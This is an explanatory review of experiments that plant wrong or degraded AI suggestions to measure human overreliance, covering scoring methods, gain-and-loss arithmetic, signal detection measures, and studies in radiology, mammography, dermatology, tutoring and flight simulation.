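# Experiments that give people deliberately wrong or degraded AI suggestions

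## How wrong advice is built into an experiment

In some experiments on AI assistance, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. Participants do a task, such as reading X-rays, diagnosing a patient from a written case or reviewing code, with suggestions from an AI system or something that looks like one. The researchers either plant individual errors in the suggestions or supply a less accurate tool, and they record how participants respond. Psychologists used this method to study cockpit automation decades before language models existed, and researchers in medicine, computer science and education have since adopted it.

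Experiments use deliberately wrong advice because people using an accurate AI system do not necessarily become as accurate as the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have ignored good answers, adopted bad ones, or both, and average scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

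### An invented case

Suppose a group of radiologists reads 50 chest X-rays for lung nodules. Follow-up scans have already shown which films contain one. Software prints "nodule" or "no nodule" beside each film, but on ten films the researchers swap the label, so that a film with a nodule is labeled "no nodule". A second group reads the same films without labels. The researchers manipulate whether the label is correct and measure the radiologists' answers, and perhaps their reading time and confidence. The error rate, or the share of AI suggestions shown to a participant that are wrong, is 20%.

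Now suppose that on the ten mislabelled films, the radiologists with labels answer correctly 55% of the time and those without labels 80% of the time. The error detection rate, the share of wrong suggestions that participants notice and reject or correct, is then 55%. Strictly, overreliance means following wrong AI advice when one would have done better alone. The radiologists with labels got 45% of these films wrong, but those without labels also got 20% wrong, so the false labels account for only the difference of 25 percentage points. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice when following it would have helped, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct "nodule" label and misses the nodule. One explanation for overreliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, such as what is visible on the film.

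Some papers define overreliance less strictly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the common definition, which includes adopting a system's output when it is wrong. They distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used a traditional scoring method based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which also uses the answer a person gave before seeing the advice.

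| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional scoring | Scoring that uses the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
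| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The choice matters in cases like the top row, where a radiologist has already missed the nodule and then sees a false "no nodule". Traditional scoring counts the radiologist as overreliant even though the label didn't change their answer. Schemmer's scoring leaves such cases out and yields two measures, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains. Relative AI reliance is the share of people with a wrong first answer and correct advice who switch to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of people with a right first answer and wrong advice who keep their answer.

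A high error detection rate can also mislead, because someone who rejects every suggestion catches every planted error. The rate means little without knowing how often the same person rejects correct advice. Rejecting a suggestion also doesn't prove that the person found the mistake in it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. People can check and still miss the error, or doubt an answer and use it anyway. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured the final decision, and few measured doubt directly.

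### Seeded bugs and cockpit alarms

Planting errors to see who catches them predates AI advice. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM described a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains. One member of a test team hides a known number of extra bugs in it, and the others search for bugs. Pfleeger (1998) gives the formula in *Software Quality*. If testers find s of the S planted bugs and n of the program's own, the program began with about N = Sn/s bugs of its own. Testers who find 70 of 100 planted bugs have probably missed about 30% of the real ones. A 1977 report, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, traces the arithmetic to wildlife censuses and questions the assumption that all bugs are equally easy to find, a doubt that also applies to planted AI mistakes.

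In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants ran a flight simulation while an automatic monitor detected some malfunctions and missed others. After about 20 minutes, participants caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had alternated between low and high.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a related experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the same design in the NASA report *Automation*. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, and half of them had an aid that prompted them to act. The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

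### Ways of making the advice wrong

The simplest way is for researchers to write the answers themselves and present them as AI output. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI, while 15 used a real one. Writing the answers lets researchers decide which cases contain an error, what kind it is and how obvious it is. But an invented mistake may be one that no real system would make, and participants may spot it because it looks odd.

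Editing mistakes into real model output avoids some of this. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's replies while people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The surrounding text keeps the model's fluency and tone, and a control group can get the same advice without the planted errors. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used a similar method, giving students eight suggestions from a language model for improving a written proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The sound and flawed suggestions dealt with corresponding aspects of the proposal, which makes it less likely that students rejected the flawed ones merely because they disliked the topic.

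A third source of wrong advice is the natural AI error, a mistake that a real system made by itself. Researchers run the system on cases with known answers, then include the ones it got wrong in the experiment more often than they would occur in practice. If a system errs on 2% of cases, a session of 50 cases contains one error on average, which is too few to learn much from. Including ten errors in the session raises the rate to 20%. The selected cases are not a fair sample, because whatever led to the system's errors may also mislead people, with or without its advice.

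When participants chat live with an AI, researchers can't prepare its answers in advance because they don't know what participants will ask. They can instead alter the model so that it makes errors, for instance by giving it hidden instructions or retraining it on faulty examples. This gives them less control over which errors appear, and they have to read the transcripts to find out what each person saw. The alteration may also change the model's tone or helpfulness, and participants may react to that instead of to the errors.

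All four methods can produce an error-injected arm, a group or set of cases in which researchers deliberately make particular suggestions wrong. In a degraded arm, they lower the tool's overall accuracy instead. For example, in early flight-simulator experiments reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave some participants a monitor that caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) and others one that caught nine (56.25%). Researchers use degraded arms to study how people adjust to a tool's quality over a whole session, so they need not focus much on any single mistake.

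### Choices that decide what a study can show

Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of the tool, show everyone both right and wrong advice and randomise which cases carry the errors, or do both. The most informative design rotates the errors, so that a given X-ray carries a correct label for some radiologists and a false one for others. Without rotation, researchers can mistake the effect of a difficult case for the effect of wrong advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) placed synthetic errors in the second, fourth and fifth of five writing tasks. Participants judged the AI's work less accurately on those three tasks than on the two without errors, but the tasks themselves differed, so the errors may not explain the whole gap. This matters less for the experiment's main purpose, which was to compare ways of making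 users stop and think.

A higher error rate gives more data per participant, but people who notice the errors grow wary. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by a diagram-drawing tool, of which one, three or five failed. They then asked people to bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the number of failures rose. Whether the failures fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. In the flight simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people caught the failures of the 87.5% monitor and the 56.25% one when each monitor's reliability stayed constant. These results don't contradict each other, because the bids measured willingness to use a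 tool and the simulator measured vigilance, but a result at one error rate can't be assumed to hold at another.

Researchers also choose which kinds of human error to test. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, and an omission error is failing to act because no prompt came. A false "nodule" label can cause a commission error, and software that leaves a real nodule unmarked can cause an omission error. Skitka tested both. Besides the six events without prompts, the experiment included six wrong prompts, each contradicted by accurate instruments, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such tests. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone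 was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Timing can affect whether an experiment detects an effect. People come to trust many tools through a long run of good advice, and researchers can imitate this with a warm-up phase in which every suggestion is correct. A short experiment that begins with errors may miss what happens once people are used to the tool. In the simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between constant and alternating reliability in the first ten minutes, but a significant one in every later ten-minute block.

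What participants know about the tool matters too. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments could not. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. So a belief that the aid was infallible cannot explain why they followed its wrong prompts. Other researchers don't mention planted errors until a debriefing at the end, which keeps behaviour natural but misleads people. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

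Most experimenters now ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did so, and four, some of them parts of larger projects, showed the advice from the start. The first answer shows what each person would have done alone, and Schemmer and colleagues' scoring method requires it. But asking for an answer first also changes the task, because designers use the same technique to reduce overreliance. These experiments may therefore understate how far people follow a tool that shows its suggestion immediately, as many real tools do.

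The last choice is the comparison group. An error-free AI control isolates the effect of the planted errors, while a no-AI control, which can be a separate group or a round, shows how people do without suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and online workers judge tutoring questions with and without AI suggestions. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without suggestions made the wrong choice significantly less often than people who saw them. Without this comparison, the experimenters could not have told how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. A no-AI control can also show whether an aid helps overall despite its errors. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag and followed most of its wrong prompts, but they still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, an average of 88.67 against 83.68 for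 students without it.

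## What wrong-advice arms identify that a comparison with unaided work cannot

A comparison of people with and without an AI tool, such as the overall scores in Skitka's experiment, measures only the tool's net effect. If researchers control when the advice is wrong, they can measure separately how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice harms. They can then estimate how the net effect would change if the tool became more or less accurate.

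### Gains and losses on the same cases

A radiologist could read the same X-ray without a label, with a correct label or with a wrong one, and might reach a different answer in each case. Statisticians call these three answers potential outcomes because only one of them happens. A radiologist who has seen the label can't read the X-ray as if for the first time, so no experiment can measure what a label did to one person's reading of one X-ray. But researchers can estimate average effects by randomly assigning radiologists to the three conditions and comparing how often each group is right.

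The gain from correct advice, G, is accuracy with correct advice minus accuracy without advice on the same cases. The loss from wrong advice, L, is accuracy without advice minus accuracy with wrong advice on the same cases. Suppose radiologists reading a new set of films are right 70% of the time without labels, 85% with correct labels and 45% with wrong ones. Then G is 15 percentage points and L is 25.

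If a share e of the labels is wrong, radiologists gain G on the remaining 1 − e of the films and lose L on the others. Compared with unaided reading, the labels change accuracy by

(1 − e)G − eL

At an error rate of 10%, the net change is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 25, an improvement of 11 points. At 50%, it is 7.5 − 12.5, a fall of 5 points. The labels stop helping when the two terms are equal, at an error rate of G/(G + L), which here is 15/40, or 37.5%.

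This calculation assumes that people rely on the labels equally at every error rate. But they may grow wary of a tool that often fails, as the falling bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment suggest. If wariness reduced G and L in the same proportion, the break-even rate would stay at 37.5%, but the benefit below it and the harm above it would both be smaller. If people became better at spotting wrong labels, L would shrink more than G, and the tool could make more errors before it did harm.

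### The same score from different behaviour

A trial that compares AI with no AI measures only the net effect at one error rate, which is not enough to work out both G and L. Suppose one tool is right on 90% of films and radiologists accept all its labels, so they score 90%. Another tool is right on 80%, but radiologists check its labels. They score 96% when the label is right and 66% when it is wrong, which is also 90% overall. If unaided accuracy is 70%, both trials would show an improvement of 20 points.

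The difference would appear if the tools became less accurate, for example because a hospital bought a new scanner. With 30% of labels wrong, radiologists who accept every label would score 70%, no better than without the tool, while those who check the labels would still score 87%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a similar example. An AI system is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, and researchers test two kinds of explanation for its recommendations. Users reach 60% accuracy with either kind. With one, they accept only 30% of the recommendations, all correct, while with the other they accept 90%, including every wrong one.

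In a yes-or-no task, researchers can tell these patterns apart if they also record how often users accept the advice. They can combine that rate with the system's accuracy and the users' accuracy to calculate how many correct and how many wrong recommendations users accepted. But this doesn't show what users would have decided alone.

### Splitting a trial by whether the AI was right

Researchers can also analyse the cases the AI got right in an ordinary trial separately from those it got wrong. This helps, but real systems tend to err on particular kinds of case, which people may find unusually hard or easy.

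Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) split their results this way in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Online workers answered 122 questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A separate group answered unaided.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
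| Accuracy without AI | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with AI suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |

People with AI scored 60.9% on questions where it was right and 24.6% on questions where it was wrong, a gap of 36 points. The unaided group had a gap of 24 points on the same questions, so two-thirds of the difference came from the questions themselves rather than from the AI's errors.

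Subtracting the unaided scores removes that part of the problem, but G and L are still measured on different questions. People who get 19.3% of questions right unaided can't lose more than 19.3 points on them, however blindly they follow bad advice. They might lose much more if the AI were wrong on questions they would normally get right. A split trial can measure how a particular tool's current mistakes affect people, but not how mistakes on other cases would affect them.

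Xu and colleagues interpret the lack of a significant gain on the AI's errors as a sign of overreliance, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish this. Under the strict definition, overreliance would lower accuracy below the unaided level, and accuracy on these questions rose slightly. One reason may be that people saw two suggestions, so one could be right even when the model's main answer was wrong. The stronger evidence is that when the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in only 22% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. But people chose whether to adopt a suggestion, and those who did may have known less about the question to begin with.

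The AI's errors don't always fall on questions that people find hard. In Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which a chatbot may be manipulating someone, Xu and colleagues found that people and the model failed on almost entirely different conversations. People noticed attempts to extract personal details that the model missed, but they missed suspicious links that the model detected. Wrong advice about the attempts to extract details could do more damage, because people would often have judged those conversations correctly without it.

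### Randomising the advice within each case

Rotating the errors between participants solves this problem. Researchers prepare both a correct and a wrong suggestion for every case and randomly choose which one each participant sees. If half the radiologists see "nodule" beside film 12 and half see "no nodule", the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates G + L for that film. A third group that reads the film without a label shows how much of the difference is gain and how much is loss.

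The researchers then average these estimates across films. They can also check whether L is larger on faint nodules than on obvious ones, which a split trial can't do if the tool fails only on faint ones. However, some of the wrong labels will be implausible, such as "no nodule" beside a large, clear one.

Even with randomisation within a case, a radiologist's response to one film can depend on the others in the session. A radiologist who catches a false label on film 3 may distrust a correct one on film 4. The estimates of G and L therefore describe sessions with roughly as many errors as those in the experiment.

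### What each comparison group adds

Many experiments compare an error-injected arm with an error-free AI control. Let U be accuracy without advice and k the share of suggestions that researchers make wrong. People with error-free advice score U + G. People in the error-injected arm score U + (1 − k)G − kL. The difference is

k(G + L)

Suppose correct labels raise accuracy 15 points above unaided work (G) and wrong labels lower it 25 points below (L). If one label in five is wrong, accuracy is 8 points lower than if every label were correct. This difference doesn't depend on unaided accuracy (U), so we can't tell from it whether the wrong labels harmed anyone or merely failed to help.

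Suppose researchers find that radiologists score 85% with correct labels and 45% with wrong ones. If the same radiologists would score 70% unaided, wrong labels lower their accuracy by 25 points. If they would score only 45% unaided, the gain from correct labels (G) is 40 points and the loss from wrong ones (L) is zero, yet the difference between the two groups is still 8 points. Researchers need a no-AI control to tell these situations apart. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because in the second situation even a tool that was often wrong would not reduce accuracy.

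| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Worked example, 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI with errors minus no AI | (1 − k)G − kL | +7 points |
| Error-free AI minus no AI | G | +15 points |
| Error-free AI minus AI with errors | k(G + L) | +8 points |
| No AI minus wrong labels, same films | L | +25 points |

An experiment with a no-AI control and randomised labels can estimate both G and L without an error-free group. Adding an error-free group lets researchers check whether wrong advice makes people use correct advice less well, by comparing the two groups on films that carry correct labels in both. If radiologists in the error-injected group do worse on those films, false labels elsewhere in the session have probably made them doubt the correct ones.

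### Mistakes people would have made anyway

The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* shows how common such mistakes can be. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each participant did one round without AI and four rounds with different versions of it. In each AI round, four of the 20 labels were wrong, all of them natural errors by GPT-4. The experimenters defined overreliance as making a wrong decision by following a wrong suggestion.

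By this measure, people had an overreliance rate of more than 50% in the round without AI, when they had no suggestions to follow. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who misjudged an item that the AI also misjudged necessarily gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, with AI labels | 66.0% | 75.5% |
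| Loss from wrong advice (L) | 14.4 points | 21.9 points |
| Wrong where the AI was right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong where the AI was right, with AI labels | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Gain from correct advice (G) | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Change in overall accuracy | +0.7 points | +2.8 points |

The tutors agreed with wrong labels 66% of the time, but the labels caused only about 14 percentage points of that agreement. A fairer measure of the effect is the share of right answers that the labels turned wrong. Without AI, tutors got 48.4% of these items right, so a loss of 14.4 points is about 30% of the right answers they would have given. For online workers, the share is about 47%.

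The table also shows that the AI's labels influenced the tutors, even though their overall accuracy barely changed. The tutors gained a little from each correct label and lost much more from each wrong one, but correct labels were four times as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The online workers gained more from correct labels than the tutors did, and lost more from wrong ones.

Written explanations also had effects that did not show up in overall accuracy. When the AI gave its reasoning along with the label, tutors' error rate fell from 20.6% to 15.6% on the items the AI got right but rose from 66% to 75% on the items it got wrong. Across both groups of participants, written reasoning significantly reduced errors when the AI was right and significantly increased them when it was wrong, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

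The break-even error rates calculated from these figures, 24% for tutors and 29% for online workers, may not be reliable, because G and L come from different items here. People found the items that the AI got wrong much harder even without its labels, so the loss from each error might have been quite different if GPT-4 had begun to fail on the easier items.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

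G and L measure how advice changes accuracy. Researchers also measure, in several ways, how people respond to the advice, which can help explain the gains and losses.

When the answer is a number, such as a drug dose, experimenters often calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A physician who plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way towards it, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. Zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it completely. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, with 19 intensive-care physicians who chose doses before and after seeing a safe or unsafe recommendation.

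Dividing by the original distance matters because the final distance from the advice doesn't show how far someone moved. The physicians' final doses of vasopressor, a drug that supports blood pressure, were on average 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the safe recommendations and 0.30 away from the unsafe ones. That alone doesn't prove that they resisted the unsafe advice, since it may have been much further from the dose they already had in mind. But when the first answer is close to the advice, the weight of advice formula divides by nearly zero, so small changes produce very large weights. A high weight indicates a bad decision only if the advice was wrong, so researchers need to report weights separately for right and wrong advice.

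*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures for answers that are either right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer after wrong advice. Both are closely related to G and L. In the radiology example, 30% of first answers are wrong, so a gain of 15 points means that radiologists correct half of them. The other 70% are right, so a loss of 25 points means that they keep 45 out of every 70, or about 64%. This assumes that nobody abandons a right answer that the advice confirms, or finds the right answer after advice that repeats their mistake.

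Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people corrected 30% of their wrong first answers after right advice and kept 72% of their right ones after wrong advice. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised the share corrected to 39% but did not significantly change the share kept.

The AI in this experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice people saw was wrong. When the advice came without explanations, people's accuracy fell by 1.6 points after they saw it. If they had responded the same way to advice with the AI's usual 14% error rate, and the chosen reviews were typical, their accuracy would have risen by roughly 9 points. The fall therefore reflects the experiment's high error rate more than whether the tool would help in ordinary use.

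The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown example-based explanations were more likely to correct their mistakes after right advice than people shown feature-based ones, but less likely to keep a right answer after wrong advice than people shown no explanation. A single score for appropriate reliance would combine these effects and might show no difference.

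#### Telling errors apart and being suspicious

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how people oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one.

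H is the share of wrong suggestions that a person rejects, and F is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The criterion, c, is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before rejecting a suggestion.

Suppose three radiologists review the same labels:

| | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
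|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Carla | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Anna and Ben have the same error detection rate, but Ben achieves it by rejecting most labels, right or wrong. Carla catches fewer errors than Ben because she demands stronger evidence before rejecting a label, but she is nearly as good as Anna at telling wrong labels from correct ones. To estimate these values, researchers must show each person enough correct advice and enough wrong advice. For example, someone who catches all of only three planted errors has an infinite z(H), so the formula can't give a usable estimate.

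Explanations may change how much people follow advice without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

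Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, and others had help from GPT-4, with outputs selected to be right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people without AI did, which makes false positives more likely and misses less likely. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

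If the task had been identifying suspects, such a shift could have meant more false accusations with no change in the accuracy score. However, Benk and Miller showed the same AI answer to a given puzzle to everyone who received one, so the size and direction of the shift may depend on how often GPT-4 happened to label a theme as present. Randomising its answers within each puzzle would test this.

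#### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Following wrong advice can still be a good decision. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, a radiologist is right 70% of the time, and the radiologist cannot tell which of the tool's labels are wrong. The radiologist then does best by accepting every label, including the planted errors.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that arises when researchers ignore this. People with AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet when researchers count mistakes case by case, they often find that most come from following wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less.

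Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's answer in each case. They also calculate a baseline, which is the score from always trusting oneself or always trusting the AI, whichever is higher. The gap between the ideal score and this baseline is the most that combining human and AI judgment could add.

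Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. Suppose the ideal decision-maker scores 90 without this constraint and 88 with it, the baseline is 80, and participants score 82. Participants fall 8 points short of the ideal. Two of those points come from following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss, and six come from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each by the 10-point gap between the ideal and the baseline, giving losses of 0.2 and 0.6.

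Accepting AI recommendations at the right overall rate is not enough to ensure accurate decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts a random 70% of the recommendations from a 70% accurate system will be right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who accepts them all.

The method needs a first answer from each participant, and the ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is a unique piece of text. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an estimate that sets the ideal too high, then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one. They reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews and found that always following the AI would have scored higher than the participants did under every type of assistance. Even an ideal combination of human and AI answers would have been only slightly better than the AI alone, so participants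 had little opportunity to improve on it.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Persuading them to trust the AI less would have helped little unless they also learned to recognise which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

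## Reading medical images with wrong AI labels

Medical images suit these experiments because a biopsy or a later scan can show what an image really contained, so researchers know which suggestions are wrong. Breast-screening researchers were already studying the effects of software advice when mammograms were still on film.

### Computer-aided detection on film

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram (breast X-ray) that might show cancer. These marks are called prompts. In a British trial, 50 film readers examined 180 cases with and without a CAD tool called R2 ImageChecker. The prompts did not significantly change sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests) or specificity (the share of normal cases that they did not recall). But the tool missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

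Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore built a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool really produced these prompts, but the experimenters chose cases so that the tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had left nine of these unmarked and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the prompts. Nobody told them that the tool would do much worse than before, and some didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found the prompts more useful than in the original trial.

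These readers caught only 52% of the cancers. The experimenters wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without prompts. This second group caught 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
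| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The loss from wrong advice (L) was 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers and 13 points on cancers marked in the wrong place. Experienced readers who reviewed the films afterwards helped identify six cancers that were probably invisible. Excluding those six cancers, the study's readers still caught fewer with prompts (61%) than without (73%).

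Some of the loss may come from differences between the two groups, because the experimenters added the group without prompts afterwards and could not assign readers at random. Readers with prompts did nine points worse even on cancers that the tool marked correctly, although this difference was not significant. They also recalled slightly fewer normal cases. Both results could arise if the readers in that group were already more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered their results by nine points on every kind of cancer, missing marks would explain about 16 of the 25 points lost and misplaced marks about four of the 13.

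Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers into searching a film less carefully, or into dismissing something doubtful because the software had not marked it. Dismissing it can be reasonable. An earlier evaluation found that the tool caught about 90% of cancers and placed about two marks on every case, so a film with no marks was good evidence that a woman was healthy.

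### Switched answers on skin lesions and chest X-rays

Later researchers changed the software's answers instead of looking for cases where it failed. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. In their first experiment, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, diagnosed lesions alone and then again with help. When the help was the network's probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

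A second experiment, with 155 people, added faulty advice. On two of the 17 images in each test, the experimenters switched the network's probabilities to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points after people saw unaltered advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points after faulty advice. All the experience groups were susceptible, from the 63 people with less than a year's experience to the 14 with more than ten years. The loss may be fairly small because everyone had to give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and because some of the random diagnoses must have looked implausible.

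*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians follow wrong advice from people as well as from AI. The experimenters showed eight chest X-rays with advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the experimenters told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was inaccurate for two of the X-rays, which were chosen at random for each participant, so differences between cases can't explain the results.

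Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, even though radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. Since everyone received advice, these differences combine the gain from accurate advice with the loss from inaccurate advice.

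Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are much more susceptible than others. Among radiologists, 28% got both X-rays with inaccurate advice wrong and 28% got both right. But with only two such X-rays each, chance alone would produce a similar split. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of bad advice, 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that radiologists differ in susceptibility, and testing this would require many more X-rays per person.

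### Mammograms with a wrong category

Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the source of the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated AI system. The system suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

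| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was correct | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez and a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), both describe these differences as drops in accuracy. But nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists can't be attributed to wrong advice alone. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, since each mammogram carried the same suggestion for every radiologist.

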